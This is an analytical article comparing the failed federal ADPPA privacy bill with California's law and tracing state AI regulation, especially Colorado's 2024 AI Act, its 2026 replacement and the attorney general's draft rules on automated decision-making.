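
| Subject | California's law in 2022 | The ADPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | People can tell a business to limit its use | Companies need consent first for many types |
| Discrimination | No broad civil rights rule of its own | Bans discriminatory uses of personal data |
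| Automated decisions | Tells a state agency to write opt-out rules | No opt-out, but large companies must assess risky algorithms |
| Private lawsuits | Data breaches only, for $100 to $750 per person | Many more violations, but only for actual losses and with several hurdles |
| Banks | Covers data that federal financial law does not | Excludes banks and federal credit unions |
| Nonprofits | Generally exempt | Covered |
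| Access to past data | Back to January 2022 | The previous 24 months |

Gray emphasized the civil rights rules most. The ADPPA would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that denied people equal access to goods and services because of traits such as race, sex or disability. The ban covered indirect discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing and employment. The bill would also have required the largest companies, broadly those with over $250 million in revenue and data on more than five million people, to assess potentially harmful algorithms every year and send the results to the FTC.

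Californians for Consumer Privacy pointed out that the bill gave nobody the right to opt out of automated decisions, which matters to someone who wants a human to decide. In 2022, however, California had only told its agency to write an opt-out rule, and the agency did not finish until 2025. The federal ban would also have protected people who did not know that an algorithm was scoring them. That makes it the better answer to the problem Gray had described in her data broker testimony, although the strongest law would have included both the ban and an opt-out right.

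The group called the ADPPA's federal right to sue a right "in name only." A person would first have had to notify the FTC and the state attorney general, either of which could take over the case. Many smaller companies would have had 45 days to fix the problem, and some would have been exempt. But the CPRA did not let Californians sue a company for illegally selling their data. Compared with the CPRA, the ADPPA was weaker for victims of data breaches but stronger for almost everyone else with a privacy claim.

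The group objected that the ADPPA would invalidate the role of California's privacy agency, the first in the country dedicated to privacy. The version that the committee later approved named the agency and let it enforce the federal law "in the same manner" as its own. As Gray argued, this answered much of the objection, but the wording she quoted did not let the agency write new rules. The bill also provided no new funding. California guarantees its agency at least $10 million a year, and the group calculated that the FTC would need almost $100 million to match that per person.

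The group was also right about banks, so Gray's statement that the bill covered "all businesses and nonprofits" was too broad. The group's weakest claim was that the FCRA sets only a minimum standard and lets states go further. FPF's survey describes that law as largely preemptive. On balance, Gray was more persuasive about which measure was stronger in 2022, but "nearly every way" was an overstatement. Few experts outside California disagreed with her overall ranking, according to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation*. New America's Open Technology Institute also considered the ADPPA better in both substance and scope.

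### Whether the law could keep up

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, accepted that the ADPPA was a good bill but opposed letting it preempt state law. In a passage reprinted in PogoWasRight's *A Faustian Bargain*, he gives the bill a B+ and says Congress usually writes laws at the level of a D student. He also doubted that the right to sue would survive in practice, because the Supreme Court had made it harder to bring privacy cases in federal court. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, he attributes his skepticism to preemption. Comparing the bill with California's current law cannot settle that objection, because preemption would also block laws that states have not written yet.

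EFF made the same point about the future. Californians for Consumer Privacy cited the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 as an example, which for 36 years had let police obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. California's own law was unusually secure because legislators could strengthen it themselves but needed voters' approval to weaken it.

Gray replied that states could still pass laws on facial recognition, wiretapping, health care and banking. For everything else, she wanted Congress to give the FTC clear authority to update key definitions, such as what counts as sensitive data. The FTC had done this for COPPA in 2013, when it extended the law to the device identifiers that apps used to track children.

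The COPPA example supports both sides, because that update came fifteen years after Congress passed the law, and states have usually amended their own privacy laws much sooner. Gray's solution also had a drawback she did not discuss. Under the ADPPA, FTC regulations could override state law too, so each update might have left the states less room to legislate. Solove and EFF were right that this was a serious drawback. Whether it was worth accepting depended on where a person lived, since most Americans in 2022 lived in states without a comprehensive privacy law.

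### After the ADPPA

The bill never reached a vote in the full House. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California said it did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted further changes. Ten state attorneys general had also urged Congress not to override state privacy laws, according to BCLP's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*.

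Cantwell then helped write a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024. Advocacy groups opposed it in a letter, EFF's *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA's Approach to Preemption* (2024), warning that it could override many state and local protections. House leaders canceled a committee vote on the bill at the last minute that June. The Free State Foundation, a think tank that had criticized the APRA's private right of action, cites a report that Republican leaders objected to that provision. The two bills had offered businesses preemption of state law in exchange for letting individuals sue them, and both provisions had powerful opponents.

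House Republicans renewed their effort in February 2025 by forming a working group on privacy, as the Free State Foundation's *House Commerce Leaders Create Privacy Working Group* (2025) reports. The SECURE Data Act of 2026 has since revived the argument between supporters of a national standard and defenders of state law. Overriding state law has become politically harder in one respect, because many more members of Congress now represent people who could lose existing rights. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the committee approved the ADPPA, and 23 have them now.

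Attempts to override state AI laws have been separate from the federal privacy bills. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decisions for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Unlike the ADPPA, which would have replaced state rules with federal ones, the budget bill offered no comparable federal protections. A tenant rejected by an algorithm would have lost the protection of the state's AI law and had to rely on older laws, such as those against housing discrimination.

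In December 2025 President Donald Trump turned to an executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and it criticizes Colorado's AI law by name. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration still needs to win in court or persuade Congress to preempt state AI laws, and the order calls for a federal bill that would do so.

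## How Colorado regulates automated decisions, and FPF's part in it

The Colorado law that Trump's order criticized came partly out of meetings that FPF organized. In 2023, FPF convened a bipartisan group of lawmakers from several states to discuss how to regulate AI. According to FPF's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the group was part of a wider consultation led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney and Colorado's senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez. Maroney's Connecticut bill, Senate Bill 2, became the model for Rodriguez's bill, SB 24-205. Connecticut did not pass its bill in 2024, but Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 on May 8 of that year, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17.

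*The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) explains the law part by part. A longer report by the same three people, *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), compares it with other states' bills. Neither document mentions Gray, but she was FPF's senior director for U.S. policy at about this time, so she probably had some oversight of the work. Maroney reviewed the longer report, as did staff from the software company Workday, the trade group BSA, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology. FPF had helped with the drafting of the law it was analyzing, which gave it inside knowledge and some stake in the result.

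### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether a person could get education, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or what they would pay. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could change the outcome. Calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers were exempt unless a company used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one.

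Rice and colleagues report that state lawmakers struggled most with how much influence a system must have on a decision before the law applies. California's privacy agency first considered covering any software that "facilitates" a human decision, and companies objected that this could include an Excel spreadsheet. A 2023 California bill used the term "controlling factor," and civil rights groups objected that a company could avoid regulation by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. Colorado chose a standard between these two, which satisfied neither the companies nor the civil rights groups.

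New York City's law on hiring software suggests that the civil rights groups had reason to worry. The law covers tools that "substantially assist" an employer's decision. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers that found only 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, but outsiders can't easily tell, because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered.

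The main duty in Colorado's act was to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The definition appeared to include disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The duty applied to developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and to deployers, who use one.

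Early versions of California's AB 2930, the main rival to Colorado's model, prohibited deployers from using a tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. A later version prohibited tools for which an assessment had found a reasonable risk of such discrimination. Under a simple ban like the early one, a company might be liable even if it had tested its software carefully. A court applying Colorado's act would have asked whether the company's precautions were reasonable, and would have presumed they were if the company had met the act's other requirements, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

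Those other requirements depended on the company's role. A developer had to give deployers a summary of the training data, a description of the system's limitations, and documents showing how it had tested for discrimination. If the developer learned that its system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

A deployer had to run a risk management program, assess each system every year and after major changes, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general. It could choose how to test for bias. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data.

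Deployers would have had to notify people by the time they used the system to make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer would have had to explain the main reasons, how much the system had contributed, and what data it had used. The person could then have corrected wrong information and appealed. A human would have had to hear the appeal unless that was not technically feasible or not in the person's interest, as in an emergency where delay could endanger someone.

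Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation itself and followed a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. The act preserved people's existing rights to sue under other laws. Rice and colleagues considered it unclear whether a victim could use documents disclosed under the act in such a suit, or whether a company could cite its compliance as a defense.

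### The objections

Polis signed the bill with reservations. He worried about its effect on competition and on Colorado's technology companies, and asked legislators to focus the law on intentional discrimination. The concern about cost had some basis, since the act, unlike most state privacy laws, set no minimum revenue or number of customers for coverage. A firm with 60 employees that bought a standard hiring tool would have needed a risk program and annual assessments.

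But Polis's proposed change would have removed much of the act's purpose. Software can learn to disfavor a group from past data without anyone intending it. Federal regulators and civil rights advocates told lawmakers that a law on AI discrimination therefore had to cover disparate impact. The exemption for small deployers also carried a risk. Rice and colleagues contrast the exemption with the Federal Trade Commission's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which had used off-the-shelf facial recognition without adequate testing.

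Industry objected most strongly to the duty to report discrimination. Developers argued that they usually can't see how their customers use a system, and that one biased result is hard to distinguish from an illegal pattern. Consumer advocates thought the act was too lenient because a company could choose a test that its software would pass, or withhold information as a trade secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to leaving enforcement of the Washington privacy bill to the attorney general, and the same objection applies to Colorado's act.

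Both sets of criticisms have merit, but they call for different remedies. Lawmakers could, for example, have reduced the paperwork for low-risk uses and also let victims sue, but they reduced the paperwork and left enforcement with the attorney general.

### The 2026 replacement

The 2024 act never took effect. After failing to amend it in 2025, legislators delayed its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Polis convened a working group, which proposed a replacement in March 2026. One proposed change would let lenders combine the new notices with those that federal credit laws already require, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, Byte Back reports. By then the old act had drawn criticism from the AI industry and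 the White House, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April, and enforcement is suspended, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The suspension probably concerns the 2024 act, which has been repealed. The Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, lists January 1, 2027 as the new act's effective date and announces no suspension.

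SB 26-189 regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data to produce an output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act applies when that output materially influences a consequential decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026), the act has three main parts: developers must document their systems, deployers must notify people before and after decisions, and people who receive an adverse decision can see and correct their data and ask for human review. The main obligations do not include the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs or annual assessments.

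The new act is also narrower in other respects. It no longer covers legal services, and it now defines employment as work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. A developer must give its customers only a general statement about intended uses, known risks, training data and limitations, with instructions for monitoring and human review. But the act applies to organizations of every size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.

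Colorado now leaves discrimination mainly to older civil rights laws. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that if someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination law over an automated decision, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The act itself still gives individuals no right to sue. Until 2030, a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

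### One rejected tenant under both acts

Suppose a Denver landlord with ten employees buys a screening tool that gives each rental applicant a score from 0 to 100. One applicant scores 48 because the tool counted the eviction of another person with the same name. The property manager looks at the score and rejects the application.

Under the 2024 act, the tool would have been a high-risk system, because its score helped the manager make a housing decision and could have changed the result. The landlord was small enough to be exempt from the risk program and the annual assessment, but would still have had to use reasonable care and tell the applicant about the tool. After the rejection, the applicant would have learned the main reasons for it and the source of the eviction record, and could have corrected the record and appealed.

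The company that built the tool would also have had to take reasonable care that its scores did not discriminate against applicants like this one, and to give the landlord the results of its testing. If it later found that the tool was unlawfully rejecting Black applicants at a higher rate, it would have had to alert the attorney general and the other landlords using the tool, even if no applicant had complained.

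Under the 2026 act, the landlord can meet the first notice requirement with a prominent public notice where people apply. Within 30 days of the rejection, the landlord must describe the decision in plain language and explain the score's role and the applicant's rights. The applicant can correct the eviction record and have a person reconsider the decision. The applicant can't correct the score itself, because the right to correct excludes opinions, predictions and scores, but a reviewer with the corrected record should reach a different result.

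Either act gives this applicant similar help. The acts differ more when the data is accurate but the tool discriminates. An applicant rejected because the tool's formula disfavors disabled people has no wrong fact to correct, and may never learn how other applicants scored. The 2024 act required companies to look for such discrimination. Under the 2026 act, the applicant must usually suspect it, find evidence of it and sue under another law.

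The landlord also has more room to argue that the new act does not apply, for example if the manager says the applicant's income was too low anyway. The 2024 act covered a score that was *capable* of altering the decision, whereas the 2026 act covers one that is more than a minor factor and *affects* the outcome. The new act's definition lists scoring as one way to affect an outcome, which weakens the landlord's argument, but the attorney general's rules will determine how much.

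### California's route through privacy law

California regulates many of the same decisions under its privacy law, through rules that also take effect on January 1, 2027. The rules apply only to businesses that the privacy law covers, such as those with about $28 million or more in annual revenue or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. The ten-person landlord would probably be exempt.

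A large landlord might also fall outside California's final rules, which cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. That is a much higher threshold than the agency's original "facilitate" standard. A system is not covered if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who reads the whole application would meet this test, but one who rejects everyone scoring below 50 would not.

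Where California's rules apply, they give people more protection than Colorado's new act does. Before using the tool, the business must explain what information affects the output and what role a human plays. It must generally let people opt out in favor of another process, or appeal afterward to someone who can overturn the result. Colorado requires the detailed explanation only after an adverse decision. However, Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's act covers insurance and essential government services, which California's rules leave out.

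### The draft rules and FPF's comments

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules for the new act before it takes effect. The office published a first draft on August 11, 2026, with standards for material influence, notices after an adverse decision, and meaningful human review. The same rules implement Colorado's new law on chatbots. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26. A revised draft came out on October 6, about two weeks later than planned.

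Business groups asked for more time, but the October draft keeps the January 1 start date. The department said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The complaint about timing is fair, since companies will see those rules only shortly before they must follow them. However, the 60-day period to fix violations makes the consequences less severe, because a company can correct an honest first mistake without penalty.

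The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants the department to narrow the draft's presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. Its earlier filing, *Colorado ADMT Comments*, argued that the act's definitions were already broader than those in California's rules. By contrast, EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the department in July to close loopholes in the act. EPIC also testified for stronger rules at the October hearing.

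FPF filed comments on the October draft on the day of the hearing, asking for clarifications. A post on FPF's website about the comments credits Michelle Roitgarts, a legal intern, as a co-author. FPF had set out its main concerns in a July letter, *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189) and Chatbot Safety* (2026). In that letter, FPF asked the department to reconcile the new act with the Colorado Privacy Act, which already lets people opt out of some profiling.

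Under the privacy act, an applicant can opt out if software alone makes the decision or if a manager merely glances at the score, but not if the manager gives the score meaningful consideration and can change the result. The new act doesn't distinguish between these levels of human involvement. FPF suggested that the department consider adopting the privacy act's threshold or California's, because the new act's standard, "materially influence", is untested.

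Adopting California's threshold would give companies, including some that fund FPF, a clearer test. It would also exclude many tools that Colorado's legislature meant to cover, since a tool can "guide" or "assist" a decision without replacing the person who makes it. The department would have trouble making that change by rule because the statute defines "materially influence." FPF also suggests that the department publish examples of what the act covers, which would give companies some of the same certainty without excluding those tools. One example could settle whether the act applies to software that picks employees to lay off, which FPF considers unclear.

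Colorado's privacy rules require a company that profiles people to know the logic of its software and whether anyone has evaluated it for accuracy, fairness or bias. The new act does not clearly require the developer to provide that information. A college that buys software to score applicants might therefore be unable to explain the scores or defend itself against a discrimination claim. FPF's strongest recommendation was to read the developer's duty to disclose "known risks" broadly enough to cover what the college needs, including the results of any tests for disparate impact. The 2024 act had required developers to hand over documentation of how they tested for discrimination, so this reading would restore part of what the legislature repealed, though it would not require developers to run the tests.
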